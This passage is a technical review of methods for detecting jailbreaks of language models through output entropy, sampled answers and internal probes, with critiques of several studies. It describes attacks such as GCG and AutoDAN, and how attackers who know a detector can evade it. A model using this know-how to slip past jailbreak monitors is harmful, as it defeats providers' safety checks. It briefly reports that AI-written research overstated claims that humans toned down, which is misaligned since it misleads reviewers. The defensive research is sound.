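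The first test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. The second used 200 of each, based on XSTest, a public test set whose harmless prompts are meant to resemble dangerous ones. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of the prompts in the first test. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were successful jailbreaks, recall is the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

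| Model | Score, harmless | Score, jailbreak | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
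| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.09 | – | – | – | 0.35 |

The detector fails on Vicuna, where jailbreaks score slightly lower than harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues expect this of a model with weak safety training, since Vicuna also answered 86% of the plainly harmful requests. On Falcon3, none of the 50 jailbreaks worked, so the low scores probably reflect confident refusals and are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a successful attack.

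The threshold leads to a high false alarm rate because, by definition, a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it score above it. On Llama 3 8B, the detector caught all 50 jailbreaks, but its precision of 0.72 implies that it also flagged about 19 of the other 100 prompts.

The threshold may not carry over to new harmless prompts either. For Llama 3 8B, the 75th percentile was 0.21 on the original 50 harmless prompts, but on a larger set of 2,000, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.13 to 0.34. If scores are evenly spread within that range, about 56% of the larger set would exceed 0.21. Rubenbauer and colleagues consider the two sets similar enough to show that 50 prompts generalise fairly well. The larger set may include some harmful requests, because it was filtered only by keyword search, but the difference is still large for a fixed threshold.

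The jailbreaks in the first test also varied little in form, because the researchers put all 50 harmful requests into the same wrapper, with one version for most models and another for Llama 2. They chose the first version because it worked best of ten candidates on Llama 3 8B. It combines a persona with randomly inserted words and a request to communicate in a code. A model that tries to answer in an odd style may have high surprisal even when the request is harmless, but the test included no harmless requests in the same wrapper.

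SENTRY had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 1B, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, on every model in the first test except Vicuna. But Llama Guard received only ten tokens of each answer, which are often too few to contain anything harmful. Length-normalised surprisal over the same ten tokens is a fairer baseline. It matched SENTRY on Llama 2 and beat it on Vicuna, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.45, but did worse on the other five models.

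### The direction of the signal

Candogan and colleagues report that negative log-probabilities shift to smaller values under attack, while Rubenbauer and colleagues report higher entropy. A smaller negative log-probability means a more likely token, so Candogan and colleagues' finding seems to imply that attacks make the model more certain.

The apparent conflict arises because the methods use different tokens. SENTRY uses only the token that appears in the output, which is the most likely one under greedy decoding. Single-Pass Detection uses the 50 most likely tokens, at most one of which appears. When a distribution becomes flatter, the top token's probability falls and the probability of the other 49 rises.

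Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 on a harmless prompt and 0.6 on a jailbreak, and 49 other tokens share the rest equally.

| Quantity, in nats | Harmless prompt | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the top token | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Average negative log-probability of all 50 tokens | 8.33 | 4.72 |
| Token entropy | 0.09 | 2.23 |

The average over 50 tokens falls while surprisal and entropy rise. Candogan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token directly on 1,000 harmless and attacked prompts and found it higher under attack, which matches the general direction of the other paper's results.

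Another of their experiments shows the same relationship in reverse. They prompted Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless prompts with a fixed phrase, which it did 96.5% of the time. The negative log-probabilities at the first token then shifted upwards, as expected when one token becomes nearly certain and the others lose probability. False alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The phrase was one that GCG and AutoDAN are designed to elicit, so the classifier wasn't simply reacting to a compliant opening.

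The direction reverses for Vicuna in the other two studies. Chen and colleagues found higher first-token confidence under AutoDAN when they didn't add an instruction, and SENTRY's scores were slightly lower on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts. Candogan and colleagues say they saw their shift with several kinds of attack. The studies used different harmless prompts and different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but we can't assume the direction will always be the same.

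The reversal may occur because entropy depends on how completely an attack succeeds. Entropy is the same whether the model refuses 99% of the time or 1%, so a fully successful attack can leave the model as confident as it was when it refused. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the reversal to AutoDAN's optimisation, which they say makes the model more confident in its tokens than harmless prompts do.

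A fixed rule such as "flag low confidence" fails when an attack raises the model's confidence. Single-Pass Detection still caught 95.8% of AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna 13B, because its classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate an attack. However, it needs examples of each attack family.

### Attackers who know the detector

Chen and colleagues tested their detector on Vicuna 7B against an attacker with full knowledge of both the model and the detector. The AUROC fell to 0.476, slightly worse than chance. When they applied attacks developed on other models to Vicuna, the AUROC was 0.902 for attacks from Llama 2 and 0.889 for those from Guanaco. They suggest keeping the detection method secret, but this protects the detector only until an attacker learns or guesses the method.

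Candogan and colleagues modified GCG to also optimize for keeping the model's output distribution close to the average for harmless prompts. On Llama 2, ordinary GCG attacks usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps, but the modified version never succeeded within 500. They suggest that a harmful answer is inherently unnatural for the model, so an attack may not be able to meet both goals.

The test is weaker than it sounds because ordinary GCG attacks were already within the harmless range on this measure. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average was 0.2 to 0.5, compared with 0.03 to 0.62 for individual harmless prompts, yet the classifier caught nearly all GCG prompts on Llama 2. Staying close to the average is neither necessary nor sufficient to evade the classifier. A more relevant attack would target the classifier's decision, as Chen and colleagues did with their own classifier.

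Rubenbauer and colleagues didn't test SENTRY against attackers who adapt to it. They acknowledge this limitation and say that attackers could design prompts to keep the model's uncertainty low. The results for Vicuna show that jailbreaks with low scores already exist, at least on a model that rarely refuses.

### Models that reason before answering

A perplexity filter uses only the prompt, so it works the same way whether or not the model reasons before it answers. The output-based detectors rely on the first tokens being the start of the reply, but a reasoning model's first tokens are usually the start of its reasoning. The studies of first-token confidence and Single-Pass Detection didn't include any reasoning models.

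SENTRY's tests included one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, which is open and shows its reasoning. The program stopped generating after ten tokens, when the model would normally still be reasoning. The keyword search counted 94% of the plainly harmful requests as answered, but the opening words of a chain of reasoning rarely contain a refusal phrase, even if the model refuses later. The labels are therefore unreliable, and so is the F1 of 0.75.

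The 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores for this model's jailbreaks were both 0.81, so at least half of the prompts had almost exactly the same score. This would happen if the shared wrapper led the model to begin its reasoning with the same ten words each time. If so, the detector was detecting a stock opening, and the score had little to do with whether the model would comply.

A provider could wait until the reasoning ends and measure the entropy of the first token of the visible answer, but if the reasoning has already settled whether the model will comply or refuse, the entropy will be low in both cases.

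## Detecting jailbreaks by sampling several answers

Sampling several complete answers to a prompt avoids the problem with reasoning models, because each sample comes with its own reasoning. If the model refuses a prompt half the time, about half of the sampled answers will be refusals. The method also works with closed models that return no log-probabilities.

The hypothesis is that a jailbreak creates a conflict between instruction-following training, which pushes the model to do what the prompt asks, and safety training, which pushes it to refuse. If neither effect is clearly stronger, answers sampled from the same prompt should differ in meaning, so their semantic entropy should be higher than for an ordinary prompt.

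### What five answers can reveal

Suppose a detector samples five answers and sorts them into refusals and compliant answers. Three refusals and two compliant answers give an entropy of 0.673 nats. Five refusals give 0, and so do five compliant answers. A jailbreak that works every time therefore gets the same score as a prompt the model always refuses, and the score is highest for jailbreaks that work about half the time.

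Small samples miss some of the remaining conflict because all the sampled answers can fall on the same side, which makes the score 0. The table shows how often this happens.

| Probability of a refusal | Five answers agree | Ten answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 80% or 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% or 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% or 2% | 90% | 82% |

If the detector instead clusters answers by meaning, as semantic entropy normally does, five compliant answers that each describe a different method fall into five clusters and have an entropy of 1.609 nats. The detector could then flag a fully successful jailbreak. But a harmless request for a poem can also produce five clusters, even if all five poems share a theme. Any threshold low enough to catch the three-to-two split would flag those poems too.

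With only two clusters, the poems score 0 because all five comply. A detector that can recognise refusals could count them instead, which would at least distinguish five refusals from five compliant answers. But neither the count nor the entropy can distinguish a fully successful jailbreak from a harmless prompt, since the model complies every time in both cases.

Sampled answers can also disagree without a jailbreak, as Larsen found by repeatedly testing plainly harmful requests. Safe requests can be borderline too. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures how inconsistently models accept or refuse close paraphrases of the same safe request. According to the paper, a jailbreak defence can look strong overall and still make such contradictory decisions. The paper compares wordings, not repeated answers to one wording, but a request this close to the boundary between acceptance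 and refusal may well get mixed answers when repeated. A detector based on disagreement would then flag a harmless user.

Varying the prompt instead of resampling the answer can also fail to produce disagreement. The audit by Pratap and colleagues included Erase-and-Check, a defence that deletes parts of a prompt and checks whether the rest is safe. On fluent jailbreaks, the checks for a given prompt came out either all safe (84.28% of records) or all unsafe (15.72%). The entropy over these verdicts would therefore be 0 for every prompt, including those that got past the defence. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defence erased about 40 tokens or about 200.

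### The Consistency Confound

*The Consistency Confound* is the most direct test of the conflict hypothesis. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe their four attempts at automated research, of which only this one produced a finished paper.

The study sampled several answers per prompt from Llama and Qwen models, using prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, another public test set. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and grouped answers with similar embeddings into clusters. Comparing embeddings replaced the entailment test that Farquhar and colleagues used.

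Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. Simpler baselines consistently did better, and the results depended heavily on the settings. The paper attributes 73% to 97% of the misses to what it calls the consistency confound. The model gives nearly the same stock refusal every time, so the entropy is low and the detector classifies the prompt as safe.

These miss rates are a poor measure of how much harm would get through, because a harmful prompt that the model refuses counts as a miss even though it does no harm. If a model gave the same refusal to every harmful prompt, it would be perfectly safe on this test, but the detector would miss all of them.

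Excluding the missed refusals could put the detection rate anywhere from about 7% to 85%, depending on how the two ranges combine. The rate is highest if the detector missed 85% of prompts and 97% of those misses were stock refusals, since it then caught 15 of the remaining 18 or so prompts in every 100. It is lowest if the detector missed 98% and 73% of those misses were refusals, since it then caught only 2 of the remaining 28. A test of the conflict hypothesis should report results for successful jailbreaks separately.

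The study's plan defined the confound as a high rate of duplicate answers (above 0.6) in at most two clusters, but didn't require the answers to be refusals. If the paper counted misses this way, some of the 73% to 97% could be jailbreaks that worked consistently, which would be a much more serious failure.

The simpler baselines' advantage over semantic entropy partly supports sampling, because it suggests that sampled answers contain information that this version of semantic entropy discards. Two of these baselines are named in the plan. They are BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, and the variance of the answers' embeddings. Both can measure agreement between sampled answers without clustering them. Graded similarity likewise improved results in question answering. According to the abstract, the conflict hypothesis holds in limited cases.

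Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments, and Claude Code ran them and wrote the paper. Trehan and Chopra report that AI did at least 95% of the design, execution and writing, and 50% to 95% of the hypothesis development. The code passed the conference's audit, but people had to catch degenerate outputs and statistical problems that the system had missed, and tone down its claims. The system also initially ignored a field in the HarmBench data that held the context for each request.

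Three of the four reviewers, including the only human, rated the paper a borderline accept. One AI reviewer noted that the entropy measure wasn't the standard one and that the paper didn't compare its detector with ones that examine content. The human reviewer also wanted tests against stronger defences. The fourth reviewer, an AI, found no significant weaknesses and rated the paper a strong accept. The paper's result is good evidence against this detector, but weaker evidence against semantic entropy with standard clustering.

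### Whether stronger alignment weakens the signal

The paper's subtitle is "Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection". The original plan was to show that semantic entropy works. One prediction was an AUROC above 0.85 for telling harmful prompts from harmless but difficult ones. When the first experiment failed, an AI agent changed the goal to explaining the failure, and the system wrote new hypotheses. The table compares the new hypotheses with the results in the abstract.

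| Revised hypothesis | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Simpler baselines beat semantic entropy on both test sets | Simpler baselines consistently ahead |
| Performance collapses when the clustering threshold or number of answers changes | Extreme sensitivity to settings |
| Over 80% of misses come from consistent answers | 73% to 97% |
| AUROC is below 0.55 after controlling for answer length | None |
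| Rewording prompts hurts semantic entropy more than the baselines | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B has a lower AUROC than smaller models | None |

Only the last hypothesis would support the subtitle, and the abstract reports no measurement for it. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because a model with 72 billion parameters differs from a smaller one in many ways besides its safety training. A better test would compare the same model before and after alignment training.

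There is a theoretical reason to expect such training to make answers more alike. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback can maximise its average reward by giving all its probability to the single highest-scoring answer. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best distribution is then:

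p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.5 higher. With β = 1, their probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and the entropy is 0.66 nats. With β = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007, and the entropy falls to 0.04 nats. A small difference in reward can therefore remove nearly all the variety in the answers, but only if the penalty is weak relative to the rewards.

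For harmful requests, this loss of variety is intended. For example, more effective consistency training leaves less disagreement to detect, but fewer jailbreaks also succeed.

### Answer diversity before and after training

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, measured the effect on ordinary questions. Liu sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and put two answers in the same cluster if enough of their pairs of adjacent characters matched. With ten answers, the highest possible entropy is 2.303 nats.

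| Model and training stage | Questions with one cluster | Average number of clusters | Average semantic entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 2.158 |
| Qwen3-14B, fully trained | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 2.170 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on example answers | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.024 |
| Zephyr 7B, the same plus preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.897 |
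| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 2.209 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 0.0% | 9.02 | 2.123 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after all stages | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.174 |

The drop in diversity is large for Qwen, modest for Zephyr and almost absent for Tulu. The evidence is mixed on Liu's conclusion that direct preference optimisation is the main cause. In the Zephyr series, the number of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster rose from 3 to 8 out of 200 during that stage. But the average number of clusters fell by about as much when the model learned from example answers (0.65) as during direct preference optimisation (0.62). In the Tulu series, the later stages, which also included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, raised the average slightly. Qwen's developers haven't published the intermediate versions, so nobody can tell which stage caused the largest drop.

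The size of the effect also depends on answer length. Liu's main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, Qwen's answers formed a single cluster for 32% of the questions at that limit, 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Longer answers can differ more in wording, so part of this decline comes from the clustering method.

Matching pairs of characters measures wording more than meaning. With character pairs, 28.5% of the 200 questions had all their answers in a single cluster. When Liu instead used entailment models, as in standard semantic entropy, only 6.0% to 9.0% did. On the full set of 790 questions, the share was 40% with character pairs and 79% with embeddings. For example, all ten answers about eating watermelon seeds said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, but they gave different details. An entailment model may separate such answers because of the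 details, while a loose embedding threshold can also merge answers that differ in meaning.

The embedding results are very sensitive to the similarity threshold for grouping answers together. With Mistral 7B Instruct, 14% of 50 questions had a single cluster at a threshold of 0.90, 78% at 0.85 and 94% at 0.80. A second embedding model gave 52%, 92% and 98%. The two embedding models' cluster counts were almost uncorrelated across questions (r = 0.033). Liu treats this as independent confirmation that answers are uniform, but it also means that the two models differ on which questions have uniform answers, and a detector has to identify those questions correctly.

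This may help explain the sensitivity in *The Consistency Confound*, which also used embeddings. In its revised plan, *The Consistency Confound* predicted that performance would collapse when the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.2. If that threshold is a distance, 1 minus the similarity, this change is the same as going from 0.90 to 0.80 in Liu's test. Some of the answers' apparent consistency could then come from the threshold.

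Training doesn't always make a model's wording less varied. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions. When training made a model more certain of its choice, the vocabulary of its explanations became either more or less varied, depending on the model and the measure. Variety in wording is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain a model is about its answer.

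*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) is more encouraging for sampling. It regresses how far apart sampled answers are in meaning on the average entropy per token, and finds a slope of 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for fine-tuned ones. The same increase in token entropy therefore goes with nearly three times as much additional variety in meaning in fine-tuned models. The total variety can still be lower after fine-tuning, but more of the remaining uncertainty concerns meaning, which semantic entropy is meant to measure.

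Liu argues for the opposite pattern, in which token entropy survives training while variety between answers collapses. The figures for the Zephyr series don't support this. Average token entropy fell by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while semantic entropy fell by only 13%. The base model's semantic entropy was already close to the maximum for ten answers, which may hide part of its fall.

### Effects on detecting wrong answers

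On questions where all the answers form one cluster, semantic entropy can do no better than chance at detecting wrong answers. Liu found that mean token entropy still reached an AUROC of 0.603 on these questions. The results on all 790 questions were as follows.

| Method | AUROC | Generations per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.599 | 1 |
| Similarity between sampled answers | 0.588 | 6 |
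| Semantic entropy, character pairs | 0.548 | 11 |
| Semantic entropy, embeddings | 0.542 | 11 |

All four are weak, and the difference between the first two isn't statistically significant. Loss of diversity explains only part of semantic entropy's poor result, because its AUROC was just 0.572 even on questions where the answers formed several clusters. The choice of test matters too, because a model may repeat a popular misconception in every sample.

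Longer answers gave better results. With up to 200 tokens per answer from Mistral 7B Instruct, semantic entropy reached 0.639 with entailment clusters and 0.625 with character pairs on 200 questions. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 on models that had all had instruction training, including Llama 2 Chat, which had also had preference training. Alignment training can weaken semantic entropy, but not for every model and task.

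Liu suggests sampling ten answers per question and not relying on sampling-based uncertainty if all ten fall into a single cluster for more than 5% of questions. That cut-off has little support, since the share of single-cluster questions depends heavily on answer length and clustering. For jailbreaks, the check would also need to treat refusals separately, because a high share on harmful requests could simply mean that the model refuses reliably. Liu didn't filter out refusals and warns that stock refusals from commercial models could inflate the share.

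### The cost of extra answers

Sampling five extra answers per prompt means generating six answers instead of one, and comparing them takes further computation. Because jailbreaks are rare, nearly all of this computation is used on harmless prompts. If a provider receives 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks, it has to generate 500,500 extra answers, of which only 500 are for jailbreaks. Generating the answers in parallel shortens the wait, but the provider still has to hold back its reply until the comparison is finished.

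A first check that takes little compute could reduce the number of prompts that need sampling. Liu tested a similar arrangement for detecting wrong answers, using token entropy alone for 57% of 401 questions and adding a second check, based on embeddings of the questions, for the rest. The AUROC was 0.538, compared with 0.532 when both checks ran on every question, so skipping the second check did not reduce performance, but both scores were close to chance. For jailbreaks, a first check based on uncertainty would also tend to miss the fully successful attacks that sampling misses.

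Shorter samples are another option, because many models either refuse or start to comply within their first few tokens. For a 500-token answer, five 20-token samples add 20% more tokens, while five full-length samples add 500%. Short samples would miss refusals that come after the model starts to comply. They also don't work for reasoning models, because each sample has to include the full reasoning before a refusal can appear.

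## Reading uncertainty from inside the network

A detector can check the model's internal computation for signs of uncertainty, sometimes before the model has generated any tokens. This avoids the extra computation of sampling several answers, but it requires either an open model or a provider that runs the detector.

Researchers have tried three kinds of internal measurement on jailbreaks. All of them go by the name of entropy, but they describe different things.

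| Method | Input | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | One hidden state | Whether the model's answers would differ in meaning if it answered several times |
| Logit-lens entropy | Hidden states of one layer, at every token of the prompt | How widely a provisional next-token distribution spreads |
| Attention entropy | Attention weights | How widely the model draws on earlier tokens |

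Attention entropy can differ from next-token entropy. An attention head that spreads its weight equally over four earlier tokens has an entropy of 1.386 nats, but the model may still assign nearly all the probability to one next token.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. They prepared the training data in four steps:

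1. The model answers a question greedily, and the program saves its hidden states.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1.
3. The program clusters the ten answers by meaning and calculates their discrete semantic entropy.
4. A threshold turns each entropy into a label, "high" or "low".

The threshold splits the entropies into two groups in the way that minimizes the total squared distance of each value from its group's average. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0 nats. A threshold between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.21, while one between 0.3 and 0.5 gives 1.25, so the first is better.

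The probe itself is a logistic regression:

P(high) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The output is the probability that the entropy is high, not an estimate of the entropy in nats. The labels come from the model's own answers, so creating them doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

Kossen and colleagues estimate that ordinary semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. The probe needs this computation only during training. In use, it adds just a weighted sum over the few thousand numbers in one hidden state.

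They tested probes at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the question but written nothing, and at the last token of the answer, just before the end-of-text marker. A probe at the prompt position could let a system decline a question without generating anything.

The tests covered TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open, four of the question sets from the 2024 study of semantic entropy. The models were Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini for short answers, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B for full-sentence answers. At the end of short answers, the probe distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The AUROC was slightly lower when the probe was applied before generation.

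Later layers generally worked better for short answers, while the best layer for full sentences was more often in the middle of the network. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a sentence often depends on grammar and has little to do with whether the model can answer correctly.

One of the highest scores was on BioASQ, where the probe for Llama 2 7B did very well even in early layers. A simpler explanation for this score is that the probe recognised yes-or-no questions, which are common in BioASQ and tend to have low semantic entropy because they allow so few different answers. A probe could do this without detecting whether the model was uncertain.

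To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the TriviaQA questions again, this time with a passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predictions, which had clustered around 0.9, fell too. The probe was trained without passages, so it can't have learned to associate them with low entropy. But a passage changes the hidden state in many ways, and a control with an irrelevant passage would show whether the drop depends on the passage containing the answer.

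### From uncertainty to wrong answers

Kossen and colleagues also used the probe to detect wrong answers and compared it with an accuracy probe, which has the same form but is trained on labels marking answers as right or wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two probes performed about equally well. Depending on the model, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the accuracy probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe.

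The entropy probe did better in every comparison on datasets that the probes had not seen in training, by 0.022 to 0.105. The paper describes this test in two conflicting ways. According to the text, the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on all the others, but according to a figure caption, they were trained on all datasets except the one being tested. The first version would be harder because the training data would be less varied.

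Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the entropy probe's advantage. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so it should be easier to find in the hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. The second is that an accuracy probe may learn shortcuts that don't carry over to other datasets, such as which subjects the model is bad at in one dataset. Their results support the first explanation, since the entropy probe predicted semantic entropy much better than the accuracy probe predicted correctness.

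Sampling still detected wrong answers better than either probe. The entropy probe is therefore an approximation that takes less computation, and it can't be expected to correct the faults of semantic entropy itself. Even a perfect probe would give the same score to a model that always refuses a jailbreak prompt and one that always complies in the same way.

### Labels that take safety into account

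Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) adapted the idea to jailbreaks in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from several layers of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, taken at the last token before generation. They describe the training labels as "safety-aware entropy scores derived from clustered model responses".

That description fits several formulas, which would label some jailbreaks differently. Suppose the score is the semantic entropy multiplied by a weight that is higher when some of the answers are harmful. If all the answers are harmful and mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, so the score is 0 whatever the weight, and the labels miss the jailbreak. Adding a separate penalty for harmful answers would fix this, but the score would no longer be an entropy. A consistent refusal could score 0 and a consistent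 harmful answer 1, although the semantic entropy is 0 in both cases.

The reported results don't show whether the probe estimates entropy. On 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, its AUROC was 0.989 and its accuracy was 96.7%, compared with 58% for calling every prompt harmful. These figures measure how well the probe separates the two sets of prompts, not how closely its output follows the entropy of the model's answers. A probe that recognised harmful topics could get the same scores without detecting any uncertainty.

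It is safer to regard the method as a classifier of harmful prompts whose labels were inspired by semantic entropy. It can still be useful, since Yigit and colleagues report that it takes 100 times less computation than defences that sample several answers. That is plausible because the method only has to read the prompt.

### Entropy through the logit lens

A model's output matrix normally turns only the last layer's hidden state into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state, as if the model had stopped computing there. This method needs no labelled answers or trained probe.

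Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used it to follow entropy through a prompt. For layer ℓ and token position t, they calculate:

p(ℓ, t) = softmax(W h(ℓ, t))

H(ℓ, t) = − Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state and W is the output matrix. The second line is the formula for token entropy, applied to the distribution p(ℓ, t). This gives a sequence of entropies for each layer, one per position. All the positions are in the prompt, so the entropy measures uncertainty about the next word of the user's text and doesn't directly measure whether the model is undecided about refusing.

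The calculation takes a single pass, but it requires extra computation. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so applying the output matrix takes about 525 million multiplications per token. Each layer examined adds roughly 7% to the computation needed to process the prompt. Nikolenko and colleagues examined eight layers per model, but a detector would need only one.

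### Trends and averages

Nikolenko and colleagues summarised each sequence in two ways. Static features, such as the mean, describe how high the entropy is. Trend features describe whether it rises or falls over the course of the prompt. One of these is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions. For a sequence of n entropies:

τ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ sgn(H(t) − H(s)), over all pairs with s before t

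The function sgn is 1 if the later entropy is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. A sequence that always rises has a τ of 1, and one that always falls has a τ of −1. A simpler feature, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction expected for harmful prompts.

Two entropy sequences can have the same average but different trends. For example, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 have the same mean, maximum and standard deviation, but Kendall's τ is −1 for the first and −0.2 for the second. If the expected direction is down, monotonicity is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Kendall's τ also stays the same if every entropy in a sequence rises by the same amount, so it is less sensitive to differences in overall level between models.

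The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three public sets of harmful requests. The harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. The table shows the average AUROC over the six pairings of a harmful set with a harmless set, at about 69% of the network's depth and at the last layer.

| Model | Direction in harmful prompts | Monotonicity, 69% depth | Monotonicity, last layer | Kendall's τ, 69% depth | Kendall's τ, last layer |
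|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Falling | 0.941 | 0.865 | 0.798 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3 8B | Falling | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| Gemma 7B | Rising | 0.759 | 0.567 | 0.796 | 0.458 |

Nikolenko and colleagues chose a depth of 69% (layer 22 in Llama) because it was the best on average across the three models. In Llama, layer 26 was slightly better, with a monotonicity score of 0.947 and a τ of 0.842. The peak is also less distinct than a single best layer suggests. Llama's monotonicity score had reached 0.931 by layer 4, an eighth of the way through the network. Qwen's barely fell at the last layer, and only Gemma shows a steep decline.

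Because the direction is reversed in Gemma, labelled examples are needed to determine whether harmful prompts raise or lower entropy in a given model. Choosing the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 0.796 into 0.204. Nikolenko and colleagues call the method training-free, which is true of the network's weights, but it still needs this calibration. They add that the direction may have to be estimated again after fine-tuning.

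Mean entropy carries little information only at some layers and in some models. At 69% depth, with UltraChat and AdvBench, its AUROC was 0.669 for Llama, 0.617 for Gemma and 0.889 for Qwen. At the last layer, its AUROC averaged over all six pairings was 0.912 for Llama, 0.638 for Gemma and 0.919 for Qwen. At Llama's last layer, mean entropy did better than monotonicity and required no logit lens, because the model's ordinary output distribution is enough.

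The last-layer averages may be slightly too high. They come from appendix tables in which no value is below 0.5, even for features that seem to carry no signal, so the tables probably use whichever direction works better for each pairing. Choosing the direction this way would have little effect on values above 0.9.

### What the logit-lens results can support

Nikolenko and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test successful jailbreaks, and they didn't check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. AdvBench consists of direct requests with no role play or other disguise, so high scores on it show that the method can tell harmful requests from ordinary chat.

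The choice of models also limits the findings. The paper lists the Llama and Gemma checkpoints by their base names, without the suffixes that mark the versions trained to follow instructions, so they appear to be base models with no safety training. If so, the trends in these two models can't come from a conflict between following instructions and refusing, because neither model learned to refuse. Nikolenko and colleagues leave tests on safety-trained models, with labels for successful attacks and refusals, to future work.

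JailbreakBench includes benign requests that resemble its harmful ones in style and topic. When these were used as the harmless prompts, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. Llama's lowest value was 0.090, with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, so the harmless prompt scored as more suspicious than the harmful one in 91% of pairs.

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt. But complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5, and 0.090 is strong separation in the wrong direction. The trend must therefore reflect some property that is stronger in JailbreakBench's harmless prompts than in StrongREJECT's harmful ones.

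Prompt length is one possible explanation. Suppose entropy falls over the first ten tokens of any text and then fluctuates at a lower level. A 12-token prompt would have a τ close to −1, while a 200-token prompt would have a τ of about −0.1. Short requests would then look harmful next to long conversational prompts, whatever they asked for. The four harmless JailbreakBench prompts that the paper analyses are all single-sentence instructions, such as to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and have τ values between −0.64 and −0.69.

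This explanation is untested. Nikolenko and colleagues mention prompt length, ambiguity and the way the text splits into tokens among the things that affect the entropy, but they leave a comparison with length and topic baselines to future work. Matching harmful and harmless prompts by length would be a simple check.

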